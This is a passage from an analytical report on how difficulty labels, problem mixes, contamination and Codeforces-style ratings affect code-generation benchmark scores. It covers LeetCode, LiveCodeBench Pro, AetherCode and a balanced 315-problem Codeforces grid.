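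Later researchers have drawn smaller samples with the same mix of difficulty levels as the test half. To save money, *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) samples 60 introductory, 180 interview and 60 competition problems, as several earlier studies did. A pass rate of 23% on 60 problems has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested four models in 2021, and none solved a single competition problem, so results in that band could not show which model was better. The best model, GPT-Neo, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and 0.57% of the interview problems, or 56 of the 5,000 in total. That count is too high, because the team read the 18 GPT-Neo programs that had passed on problems with only two or three tests and found that 9 were wrong. The paper reports a rate of such errors below 1%, but it divides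 by all the problems with so few tests. The errors make up about 16% of the problems GPT-Neo appeared to solve.

### LeetCode: half medium, mostly arrays

Arefin took all the free problems that LeetCode offered, so that collection has the site's mix of 26% easy, 51% medium and 23% hard. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) calls the mix of its 3,011 problems balanced, though the proportions are nearly the same as in Arefin's collection.

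Arrays are the most common topic in Arefin's collection, followed by strings, hash tables (which find a stored item by its key), dynamic programming and mathematics. In the larger collection, 59% of the problems have the array tag. Problems can have several tags, and "array" often means only that the input is a list, so the tag is a poor guide to the algorithm type.

Difficulty and algorithm type are also linked. In the larger collection, dynamic programming accounts for 40% of the hard problems but only 18% of the medium ones. If a model does worse on hard problems, it may be partly because it is weak at dynamic programming. A designer who adds hard LeetCode problems to a benchmark will also add a lot of dynamic programming, perhaps unintentionally.

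Arefin's nine models were all small enough to run on one graphics card, and each wrote programs in 12 languages. The "easy and medium" column below is calculated from the other two columns and the band sizes, assuming each problem has about equal weight.

| Model | All problems | Easy and medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder 9B | 23.6% | 28% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 22.2% | 26% | 11.1% |
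| Gemma 2 27B | 18.9% | 23% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite | 13.1% | 15% | 6.1% |
| Codestral 22B | 12.3% | 15% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4 | 10.3% | 12% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 2.6% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Stable Code 3B | 0.7% | 1% | 0.0% |

Every model scores less than half as well on hard problems as on the rest. Qwen's lead on hard problems is small, so it would overtake Yi-Coder overall only if hard problems made up about two thirds of the collection. Arefin gives partial credit for passing some of the tests, so the scores are not pure pass rates. They also depend heavily on how well the models can write in the 12 languages, since 63% of the failed programs did not compile.

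Stronger models do far better on the same site. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models, including DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, differed little on easy problems in Python, solving 97% to 100% of them, but differed more on medium problems (71% to 89%) and hard ones (47% to 80%). *PerfArena* (2026) tested newer models on 33 problems from each band in seven languages, and GPT-6 Astra's programs passed 100% of the time on easy and medium problems and 99% on hard ones. The best models have therefore nearly saturated LeetCode's hard band, though it still separates smaller ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, scored 99% on easy problems and 73% on hard ones.

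### Why "medium" varies between benchmarks

Even benchmarks that draw on the same site can define "medium" differently. Codeforces rates its problems numerically, from 800 upwards, and benchmark designers choose their own cut-offs. The table compares the Codeforces cut-offs from Jha and Jha, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), *ProBench* (2025) and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025).

| Benchmark | Easy | Medium | Hard |
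|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 800 | 801–1000 | 1001–1300 |
| Jha and Jha | 800–1400 | 1401–1900 | 1901–3500 |
| *ProBench* | 800–1500 | 1501–2400 | 2401–3500 |
| *LiveCodeBench Pro* | up to 2000 | 2001–3000 | above 3000 |

A problem rated 1300 is hard in LiveCodeBench and easy in the other three. One rated 1950 is hard for Jha and Jha, medium in ProBench and easy in LiveCodeBench Pro. The labels differ partly because they serve different purposes. LiveCodeBench left out problems that were probably too hard for even the best models of 2024.

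Comparing labels across sites is harder still, because the sites have no common scale. LiveCodeBench combines LeetCode's labels with cut-offs on the numerical scales of Codeforces and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. Jain and colleagues found that even problems from the two easiest Codeforces divisions were harder than those from the other sites, so they used only nine Codeforces problems. In their set of 511 problems, LeetCode supplied 113 of the 206 medium problems and AtCoder supplied 77 of the 123 hard ones. A drop in score from medium to hard therefore partly reflects the change of website. To put two sites on one scale, researchers would need the same people or models to attempt problems from both.

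### What a difficulty label measures

Besides a site's own label, researchers use three other kinds of evidence about difficulty. They do not always agree.

| Kind of label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Site's own label | The site's judgement for its users | Standards differ between sites and may change over time |
| Human acceptance rate | The share of submitted programs that are correct | People choose which problems to try |
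| Annotators' impressions | How hard a problem looks to people who read it | Models may struggle with different things |
| Models' pass rates | How often certain models solve it | Depends on the models and the wording |

*The Ballmer Peak* (2024) explains that LeetCode's acceptance rate is the share of submissions that were correct, not the share of people who solved the problem. Suppose 100 programmers each submit a solution to an easy problem and 60 succeed. Only the 20 strongest try a hard problem, and 12 of them succeed. Both problems have an acceptance rate of 60%, so the rate doesn't show that one is harder. Repeated attempts lower the rate, since someone who fails four times and then succeeds adds one correct submission out of five.

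Some evidence suggests that people skip hard problems. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, had a language model rate the difficulty of 79 problems from university programming exams. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of students who never attempted each problem. They did not check whether the weaker students were the ones who skipped, and some students may have run out of time. The effect could be larger on a practice site, where nobody has to attempt anything.

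Acceptance rates also predict model results only loosely. In Arefin's collection, their correlation with a model's results ranged from 0.13 to 0.36. Users had more trouble with binary search (48% acceptance) than with prefix sums (54%), a technique based on running totals, but Yi-Coder did better on binary search (21%) than on prefix sums (15%).

Annotators rate the problems they are given, so their impressions of difficulty avoid self-selection. *OJBench* (2025) uses a related method for part of its set, but its votes come from contestants who solved the problem, which excludes those who found it too hard.

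*TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators' difficulty ratings with difficulty estimated from five models' results. The tasks came from HumanEval+ and from ClassEval, in which models write parts of Python classes. Agreement was low, at 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One task was to replace spaces in a text with underscores, but long runs of spaces with a hyphen. Annotators thought this would take five minutes, but it was among the hardest tasks for the models because they kept mixing up the two rules. The five models are old and mostly small, so current models would probably disagree with people about different tasks.

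One problem with using models' pass rates to measure difficulty is that they depend on how a task is worded. Tambon and colleagues gave each task 18 different prompts. All five models solved one database task as originally worded, because the prompt included an example of the answer. Without the example, the task's estimated difficulty was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models' pass rates also can't rank the problems that every model solves or every model fails. Yan and colleagues gave one eight-problem exam to 120 students and ten models. All ten models solved the same five problems, while the students' pass rates on those five ranged from 25% to 96%. The labels also go out of date, because a problem that was hard for the models of 2021 may be easy for today's. And if "hard" means that models fail, then a finding that models fail on hard problems is true by definition.

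### When contamination passes for ease

Contamination also raises pass rates, which makes problems look easier than they are. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, tried to measure this effect on Codewars, a site where users write exercises for one another and grade them from 8 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). GPT-4o-mini attempted more than 14,000 exercises in eight programming languages. It beat human users at grades 8 and 7, roughly matched them at 6 to 4 and solved nothing at 2 and 1. The human figures cover only users who chose to start an exercise, so they have the same self-selection problem as acceptance rates.

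Barbero Jiménez then trained a simple statistical model to predict which exercises GPT-4o-mini would solve. Its inputs fell into three groups:

- **Difficulty:** the exercise's grade and the share of users who finished it after starting.
- **Leaked solutions:** the exercise's age and the number of users who had finished it, since each of them might have posted a solution online.
- **Programming language:** which language the exercise used and how common that language is on GitHub.

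For each prediction, he calculated how much each input raised or lowered the result, then added up the sizes of these changes. Difficulty accounted for 46.6% of the total, leaked solutions for 37.4% and language for the remaining 16%.

These figures describe how the statistical model made its predictions, about a quarter of which were wrong. They don't mean that GPT-4o-mini remembered the answers to 37.4% of the exercises, or to 37.4% of those it solved. The groups also overlap. More people finish easy exercises, so the number of finishers partly measures difficulty, and some of the 37.4% probably reflects difficulty too. Some of the 46.6% may reflect leaks, because people can copy a leaked solution, which raises the completion rate.

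The study is more useful as an answer to an argument from the APPS paper. Hendrycks and colleagues thought memorisation was unlikely to explain all of their models' results, because a model that only remembered solutions should do equally well on easy and hard problems. Barbero Jiménez replies that more people solve easy problems, so more solutions to them end up online and in training data. A model that relied partly on memory would then do better on easy problems, so a falling pass rate from easy to hard doesn't rule out contamination.

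Comparing old and new problems is a better test. GPT-4o-mini did worse on newer Codewars exercises, but human users also did somewhat worse. Barbero Jiménez notes that Codewars may have become stricter, so that an exercise with a given grade is harder now than in 2013, and his data can't separate the two explanations.

LiveCodeBench comes closer to separating a problem's difficulty from a model's prior exposure to it. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, as did GPT-4o on those published after October 2023 and Codestral on those published after January 2024. If LeetCode had simply made its problems harder, all three models' scores should have dropped at the same time. GPT-4o's drop also began around when its training data ended. The models' scores on the older problems probably made those problems look easier than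 they were.

### Language models as judges of difficulty

Asking a language model to label problems would be much cheaper than hiring annotators. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (November 2025), Tabib and Deedar had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of 1,825 LeetCode problems. Its ratings matched the site's labels 37.75% of the time, compared with 86% for LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning program trained on such labels. Of the 385 hard problems, GPT-4o rated 321 easy, 43 medium and 21 hard.

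GPT-4o's difficulty labels are less accurate than giving every problem the same label. Of the problems, 1,440 are easy or medium, so at least 720 must share one of those labels. Using that label for every problem would be right at least 39.5% of the time.

The comparison with LightGBM is unfair, though. Tabib and Deedar removed the numerical limits and acceptance rates from what GPT-4o saw, while LightGBM received both and relied on them heavily. The limits often determine which algorithm will work. A program that compares every pair of items is fast enough for a list of 100 but far too slow for a list of a million. Without the limits, a hard problem can look easy. The test shows that GPT-4o judged difficulty badly from descriptions alone, but not how well it would have done with the full problem.

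Tabib and Deedar also had GPT-4o write 385 new problems that were meant to be hard, then label their difficulty. It labeled 384 of them medium. Tabib and Deedar see this as a sign of inconsistency, but nobody else rated the problems, so the labels may have been correct.

Later studies with newer models report better results. Yan and colleagues gave a model the full problem and a reference solution, then had it rate the problem's difficulty. The service they used identified the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 79 exam problems, its ratings had a rank correlation of −0.87 with students' pass rates, so students tended to do worse on the problems it rated harder. The correlation was weaker, at −0.55, for 106 problems from an introductory course. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, had GPT-5-mini estimate how long people would need for each of 1,000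 Codeforces problems. The estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the site's difficulty ratings.

These correlations can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 37.75%, because a judge that ordered every problem correctly but set its cut-offs too high could correlate strongly and still mislabel most of them. Good ordering is enough to find the harder half of a collection, but to report how many problems are "hard", a designer also needs to check the judge's cut-offs against results from people or models.

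## LiveCodeBench Pro and AetherCode: contest ratings and expert labels

Contest sites record who attempted each problem during a contest and how strong those contestants were. Codeforces uses this information to rate every problem and every contestant on one scale, which avoids much of the self-selection that distorts acceptance rates. LiveCodeBench Pro scores models on that scale and has medal-winning programmers label the problems by algorithm type. AetherCode takes its problems from national and international competitions, and experts sort them by difficulty and algorithm type.

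### One scale for problems and solvers

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, except that the opponent is a problem. If a solver has rating R and a problem has rating d, then

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − R)/400))

Only the gap between the two ratings matters. A 400-point lead gives the solver odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (Apart from the unit, this is the item response formula from the first section.)

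| Solver's rating minus problem's rating | Chance of solving |
|---|---|
| −400 | 9.1% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

After a contest, Codeforces sets each problem's rating to the level at which a contestant would have had an even chance of solving it. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026), a contestant rated 1600 is in the top 11% of active participants, one rated 2400 (a "grandmaster") is in the top 1%, and one rated 2700 is in about the top 0.1%.

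### From results to a rating

To rate a model, the team behind *LiveCodeBench Pro* treats it as a contestant and looks for the rating that best explains its results. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model solved problem i and 0 if it failed, and let Pᵢ(R) be the chance that the formula gives a solver rated R. The estimate is the R that maximises

L(R) = Σ [ yᵢ ln Pᵢ(R) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ(R)) ] − (R − μ)² / (2σ²)

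The sum measures how well a rating fits the results. The last term pulls the estimate towards a typical rating μ, mainly when there are few results or they are all alike. A sharper peak of L(R) means a smaller standard error.

Without the last term, setting the slope of L(R) to zero gives a simple condition:

Σ Pᵢ(R) = Σ yᵢ

The best estimate of a model's rating is the one at which the formula predicts the number of problems the model actually solved. Suppose a model rated 2000 attempts 80 problems rated 1600 and 20 rated 2400. The formula predicts that the model will solve about 75. With 20 of the easier problems and 80 of the harder ones, the formula predicts about 25. The pass rate drops by about 50 percentage points, but the estimated rating is 2000 in both cases.

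LiveCodeBench Pro reports that o4-mini-high solved 75% of the "two pointers" problems, in which a program moves two markers along a list, and 37% of the problems on segment trees, a data structure for quickly answering queries about any stretch of a list. The average difficulty was 1777 for two pointers and 2629 for segment trees. The model's ratings were 1923 on two pointers and 2495 on segment trees, so it was much stronger on segment trees despite its lower pass rate there.

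The team also writes that a model that solves many easy problems gets a lower rating than one with the same pass rate on harder problems. That holds only if the two models attempt different problems. When they attempt the same problems, the rating ranks them exactly as the pass rate does, because the condition above depends only on how many problems each model solved. Ratings also allow comparisons with people and with models that attempted different problems.

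The correction also assumes that one rating describes a solver on every algorithm type. A model might perform at a 2400 level on dynamic programming but at a 1600 level on greedy problems. If it is tested on problems all rated 2000, its estimated rating is about 2187 when 80% of them are dynamic programming and the rest are greedy, and about 1813 when those shares are reversed. The ratings correct for difficulty, but the mix of types still changes the estimate by about 374 points.

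### When the problems are too easy

Even if one scale fits every type, a set needs problems near a solver's level to estimate its rating well. A solver rated 3200 is expected to solve 99.0% of problems rated 2400, and a solver rated 3600 is expected to solve 99.9%. On 100 such problems, the weaker solver fails one on average and has a 37% chance of a perfect score. After a perfect score, a higher rating always fits the results better, so the sum in L(R) has no peak and the estimate depends on the designer's choice of μ and σ.

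Faulty tests can do as much damage. If the solver rated 3600 loses one of the 100 problems to a wrong test, its 99% score implies a rating of about 3200. A benchmark would need roughly 500 sound problems rated 2400 for the expected gap between the two solvers to exceed the margin of error. On problems rated 3400, the solvers would succeed 24% and 76% of the time, so 20 problems would usually be enough.

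The original LiveCodeBench has reached this limit. As of September 1, the top three models on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026), now archived, scored between 89.5% and 90.5%. *BenchEvolver* (2026) counts 57 of 80 hard problems in the benchmark's sixth version as saturated for the strongest models. It uses an automated process to turn saturated problems into harder ones, and combines 64 of the results with 27 difficult originals in a new 91-problem benchmark. This adds more hard problems, but the generated ones have no human contest results from which to calculate a rating.

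### LiveCodeBench Pro's mix and labels

LiveCodeBench Pro came out in June 2025 with 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) for school pupils, and related contests. The team collected problems as contests took place, before solutions appeared online, and left out LeetCode because its problems are easier and more exposed to contamination.

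The difficulty bands split at ratings of 2000 and 3000. According to the team, a world-class contestant can usually solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes, while more than 99.9% of participants can't solve a hard one.

Codeforces has algorithm labels of its own, but anyone who has submitted a correct solution can edit them, and a correct solution may be a copy. The team found honest mistakes and deliberately false labels. It therefore had a top competitor label each problem again and at least one other expert check the result. The labels also place problems in three groups, according to what makes them hard:

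- **Knowledge-heavy** problems are much easier for someone who already knows the technique. One example asks for the fewest changes that make one string of zeros and ones appear inside another. With strings of up to a million characters, the solution needs the fast Fourier transform, a standard method that few people could invent during a contest.
- **Logic-heavy** problems need a long derivation, each step of which is fairly natural. The example is to count the ways of dividing numbers into groups so that the gaps between the largest and smallest number in each group don't add up to more than a limit.
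- **Observation-heavy** problems depend on one insight, after which the program is short. In the example, two players take turns repainting cells, and the solver has to notice that a table of game positions repeats every 34 entries.

| Label | Group | Share of problems | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | Observation | 28% | 1708 |
| Dynamic programming | Logic | 23% | 2431 |
| Constructive (build an object that meets given conditions) | Observation | 21% | 1849 |
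| Binary search | Observation | 14% | 2021 |
| Combinatorics (counting arrangements) | Logic | 11% | 2423 |
| Graphs other than trees | Knowledge | 7% | 2331 |
| Segment trees | Knowledge | 7% | 2629 |
| Game theory | Observation | 5% | 1900 |

A problem can have several labels, but each label belongs to only one group. This makes the groups less precise than the labels, because problems with the same label, such as "greedy choice", can be hard for different reasons. LiveCodeBench Pro lists binary search as observation-heavy but later discusses it as logic-heavy.

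Difficulty and type are linked here, as they are on LeetCode. The average dynamic programming problem is more than 700 points harder than the average greedy one, so comparing their raw pass rates would mostly measure difficulty.

### The results of 2025

The team tested 20 models without tools. These are six of them, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
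| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

None of the 20 models solved a hard problem, which LiveCodeBench Pro presented as a sign of a large gap between models and human experts. This result adds little to the ratings, because the rating formula already gives a solver rated 2116 at most a 0.6% chance on a problem rated above 3000. Even a human grandmaster rated 2400 has at most a 3% chance.

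The bands were also small. The easy and medium bands probably had 71 problems each, since all their percentages are multiples of 1/71. If so, o3-mini solved five more easy problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro and six fewer medium ones. Which model ranked higher would depend on the mix of easy and medium problems, and neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. Their totals, 67 and 68, are almost equal, yet their ratings differ by 215 points. Ratings based on the same problems would be almost equal too, so the team probably calculated them from a different selection.

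In LiveCodeBench Pro's results by algorithm label, o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level only on combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming. Most models were rated below 1500 on game theory, greedy and constructive problems. The paper concludes that models do well where they can reuse known techniques and badly where they need a new insight. It also compares 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in algorithm logic and 25 fewer in implementation, which fits that conclusion.

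The ratings by label are weaker evidence, because the model's three best types are also the three with the highest average difficulty. If a model's pass rate falls more slowly with difficulty than the formula assumes, its ratings will be too high for every type with hard problems. The results by band suggest this. A solver rated 2116 should solve about 94% of problems spread evenly between 800 and 2000 and about 19% of those between 2000 and 3000, but o4-mini-high solved 83% and 54%. However, the problems may not have been evenly spread, and the results by contest suggest the opposite. Ten models averaged a rating of 1456 in Codeforces contests for weaker participants (Division 3) and 1111 in contests open to everyone. Comparing types within one difficulty band, as Jha and Jha do, avoids the problem.

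Ratings also depend on how many attempts a model gets and what tools it can use. With ten attempts instead of one, the rating of o4-mini at its medium setting rose from 1793 to 2334, though it still solved no problems in the hard band. Some of the largest gains were on game theory and greedy problems, where a model can guess the key observation by luck. OpenAI had reported a rating of 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal to run its code.

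### The hard band since then

Codesota, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists overall *LiveCodeBench Pro* ratings for newer models, including 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the formula, a solver rated 2887 has a 34% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 3% chance of solving one rated 3500. If the hard problems were spread evenly over that range, Gemini 3.1 Pro would solve about 14% of them. This is a rough prediction from the overall rating, and o4-mini-high's results by band show how far off such predictions can be.

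The zero scores of 2025 no longer describe what AI can do in contests. The IOI is one of the contests that supply the benchmark's problems, and *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built on a Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 there in 2026. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. An IOI has only six problems, but a system can't outscore the best contestant by solving only the problems that most contestants solve.

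The result isn't comparable with the single-attempt scores in the table above, because the system writes, evaluates and revises many programs. After contest training, a smaller Nemotron model scored 291 on the IOI 2025 problems without this method and 468 with it.

### AetherCode: harder and broader?

*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks overstated models' ability because the problems were too easy and came from too few sources. LeetCode problems often ask for only one function. Codeforces contests usually have five to seven problems in two or three hours, so they rarely include problems that need long programs. An ICPC contest, by contrast, gives a team of three people five hours for 10 to 13 problems.

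AetherCode's first version has 456 problems from contests held between January 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 380 come from the ICPC and similar university contests, and 76 from school olympiads such as the IOI and its national and regional counterparts. Wang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 human solutions, and 67 experienced competitors wrote tests to catch the incorrect ones. The final tests accept every correct solution in the collection and reject every incorrect one, while the automatically generated tests alone had rejected 89.9% of the incorrect ones.

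The difficulty bands are relative to the other problems in the set. Wang and colleagues ranked the problems within each contest by how many participants solved them. Experts then merged these rankings into one, which the team split into three roughly equal bands. A fourth band, "extreme", contains problems that no contestant solved. The earlier version of the paper, *AetherCode* (2025), lists 159 easy, 145 medium, 132 hard and 20 extreme problems.

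| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 65.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% | 3.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 28.6% | 8.5% | 2.5% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 46.2% | 16.0% | 3.8% | 0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 5.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.6% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 4.4% |

Easy problems make up 35% of the set, but 64% of what o4-mini-high solved and 92% of what GPT-4o solved. In 2025 the total score therefore mainly measured performance on easy problems. The hard and extreme problems had little effect on the ranking, but they leave room for stronger models to score higher.

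These scores support the claim that AetherCode is harder than the original LiveCodeBench, on which leading models already scored over 80%, but not that it is harder than LiveCodeBench Pro. Wang and colleagues give AetherCode and LiveCodeBench Pro the same difficulty grade, and o4-mini-high solved 8% of AetherCode's hard problems but none of LiveCodeBench Pro's. Wang and colleagues also describe LiveCodeBench Pro as drawing only on Codeforces, but its makers list ICPC, IOI and university contests among their sources.

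The argument about breadth is plausible but harder to test. AetherCode has ten main categories and 144 finer labels, or about three problems per label if each problem had only one. That is enough to show that the benchmark includes a technique, but too few to measure how well a model handles it. Wang and colleagues also did not compare problems that need long programs with similarly difficult problems that need short ones, which would show whether the older sets had missed a weakness.

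AetherCode's problems also lack numerical ratings, so readers can't adjust the scores for a change in the mix. All 18 models did worse on the 56 problems from 2025 than on the 400 from 2024. Contamination would explain this, but so would harder problems, and ratings would help tell the two apart.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM-based Competitive Program Generation*, made the opposite choice about difficulty. They started with 117 problems from nine ICPC and Chinese university contests of 2024, eight of which AetherCode also uses, and removed the 21 hardest because models of the time struggled with such problems. Other filters reduced the set to 80. DeepSeek R1 solved only 5 of these with a basic prompt, so keeping the hardest problems would have made little difference at first. It solved 46 after the researchers added feedback and extra information about each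 problem. Without the hardest problems, a somewhat stronger model would soon solve nearly the whole set.

### Do rankings change between algorithm types?

The mix of algorithm types can change the ranking only if different models are strong at different types. AetherCode reports results by category, so we can check whether this is the case. The table shows six of the 18 models and four of the ten categories.

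| Model | All | Mathematics | Dynamic programming | Strings | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 35.5% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 35.6% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.7% | 31.5% | 24.6% | 29.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.3% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 16.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 17.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.5% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.8% | 7.0% | 3.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% |

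o4-mini-high leads in nine categories and ties for first in the remaining one, tree problems. The ranking of the other models depends on the problem type. Qwen3-32B and Claude 4.5 Sonnet have the same total, but Qwen scores higher on mathematics and Claude on geometry. GPT-4.1 beats Qwen3-32B on strings, though its total is almost six points lower.

How often two models change order depends on which problem types are compared. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, 3 change order between mathematics and dynamic programming, and 19 change order between mathematics and geometry. A designer could therefore replace some mathematics problems with dynamic programming and keep nearly the same ranking, but adding geometry would be more likely to change it. Some of the 19 reversals are probably due to chance, since there are only 36 geometry problems and many of the gaps between models are a few points.

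Other evidence also points to modest changes. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works through a problem at length before answering, did better than the ordinary version on nearly every problem type but worse on game theory, a label with only 27 problems. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that model rankings shifted between categories of HumanEval problems, so they picked a model for each category. This raised their pass rate for Rust programs from 85.98% to 88.41%, or four more problems out of 164. One of their four categories, graphs, contains a single problem.

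Comparing categories is harder than comparing models. All 18 models did worst or nearly worst on AetherCode's tree problems, where even the best models solved only 7.3%, while the LiveCodeBench Pro team lists trees among the types on which models do well. These results need not conflict, because LiveCodeBench Pro's ratings, unlike AetherCode's pass rates, adjust for difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn that AetherCode's tree problems may be harder than the rest.

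## A balanced grid of 315 Codeforces problems

AetherCode and *LiveCodeBench Pro* show how hard it is to compare algorithm types when some types have harder problems than others. In June 2026, Jha and Jha addressed this with a grid of 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven algorithm types and three difficulty bands. Every type therefore has the same shares of easy, medium and hard problems. They tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Stronger models have since come out, so the results are now more useful as a test of the design than as a measure of what AI can do.

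### How the grid was filled

The problems come from CodeContests, a dataset of more than 13,000 contest problems. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset to train and test AlphaCode, an early system for competitive programming. Jha and Jha kept only the Codeforces problems, because these have difficulty ratings and technique tags, and sorted the tags into seven types. That left 7,170 problems, and they took the first 15 in dataset order for each cell of the grid.

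The 7,170 problems were very unevenly distributed, with 1,100 hard dynamic programming problems but only 72 easy binary search problems. In the grid, each of these two categories has a weight of 1/21, or 4.8%.

Each model had one attempt at each problem with each of two prompts, and wrote its solutions in Python. The direct prompt asked for only code. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof before the code. GPT-4o solved 145 problems (46.0%) with the direct prompt and 116 (36.8%) with chain of thought, while Claude solved 196 (62.2%) and 200 (63.5%). The results by type and band below are for the chain-of-thought prompt. Each entry gives the number of problems GPT-4o solved, then the number Claude solved.

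| Algorithm type | Easy (of 15) | Medium (of 15) | Hard (of 15) | All (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 9 / 13 | 7 / 11 | 0 / 3 | 16 / 27 |
| Graphs | 8 / 14 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 7 | 15 / 29 |
| Greedy choice | 8 / 13 | 3 / 11 | 2 / 5 | 13 / 29 |
| Binary search | 12 / 13 | 6 / 10 | 0 / 4 | 18 / 27 |
| Mathematics | 9 / 15 | 5 / 10 | 2 / 3 | 16 / 28 |
| Data structures | 9 / 14 | 8 / 12 | 2 / 5 | 19 / 31 |
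| Implementation | 10 / 14 | 7 / 12 | 2 / 3 | 19 / 29 |
| **Pass rate, all types** | 61.9% / 91.4% | 39.0% / 70.5% | 9.5% / 28.6% | 36.8% / 63.5% |

"Implementation" problems mainly require the solver to carry out a described procedure correctly.

### The same answers under other mixes

The pass rates for each band are enough to calculate what the models would have scored on a different mix of problems. If 80% of the problems were easy, 15% medium and 5% hard, Claude's score would be 0.80 × 91.4 + 0.15 × 70.5 + 0.05 × 28.6, or about 85%. The third row of the table weights each of the 21 cells by its share of the 7,170 problems.

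| Mix (easy / medium / hard) | GPT-4o | Claude | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 55.9% | 85.1% | 29.3 |
| Equal thirds, as in the grid | 36.8% | 63.5% | 26.7 |
| 28 / 28 / 44, as in the full collection | 30.6% | 58.3% | 27.7 |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 20.7% | 43.2% | 22.6 |

Claude's score varies by 42 points across these mixes, though its answers are the same in all of them. The margin of error is only about 5 points for the equal mix and 6 for the hardest.

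Claude solved more problems than GPT-4o in all 21 cells, so it scores higher on every mix. But GPT-4o's score on the easiest mix is higher than Claude's on the hardest.

The mix also changes how large Claude's advantage over GPT-4o looks. On the easiest mix, Claude leads by 29 points and solves 1.5 times as many problems. On the hardest, its lead shrinks to 23 points, but it solves 2.1 times as many.

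### Do the algorithm types differ?

Jha and Jha call greedy problems a critical weakness of GPT-4o and describe hard dynamic programming as a general weak point of language models. A chi-squared test can check whether the totals by type differ by more than chance would explain. If type made no difference, each model would be expected to solve the same number E of the 45 problems of every type, which is 16.6 for GPT-4o and 28.6 for Claude. With Oᵢ for the number it actually solved of type i and p for its overall pass rate, the statistic is

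χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − E)² / (E(1 − p))

This gives about 2.8 for GPT-4o and 1.1 for Claude. With seven types, the test has 6 degrees of freedom, so the value would average 6 by chance alone and exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time. The totals are therefore more alike than they would usually be by chance. A version of the test that accounts for the equal difficulty bands gives 3.5 and 1.6, and the conclusion is the same.

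Difficulty has a large and clear effect. The same test applied to the three bands gives 62 for GPT-4o and 93 for Claude, and anything above 6.0 would be unusual if difficulty had no effect.

The test does not prove that the models are equally good at every type. With 45 problems per type, the difference between two of Claude's pass rates has a margin of error of 17 points or more, so the test would probably not detect a real difference of 10 points. GPT-4o's lowest total, 13 out of 45, is on greedy problems, a type on which most models also had low ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. A real weakness on greedy problems is plausible, but GPT-4o's low total is weak evidence for it.

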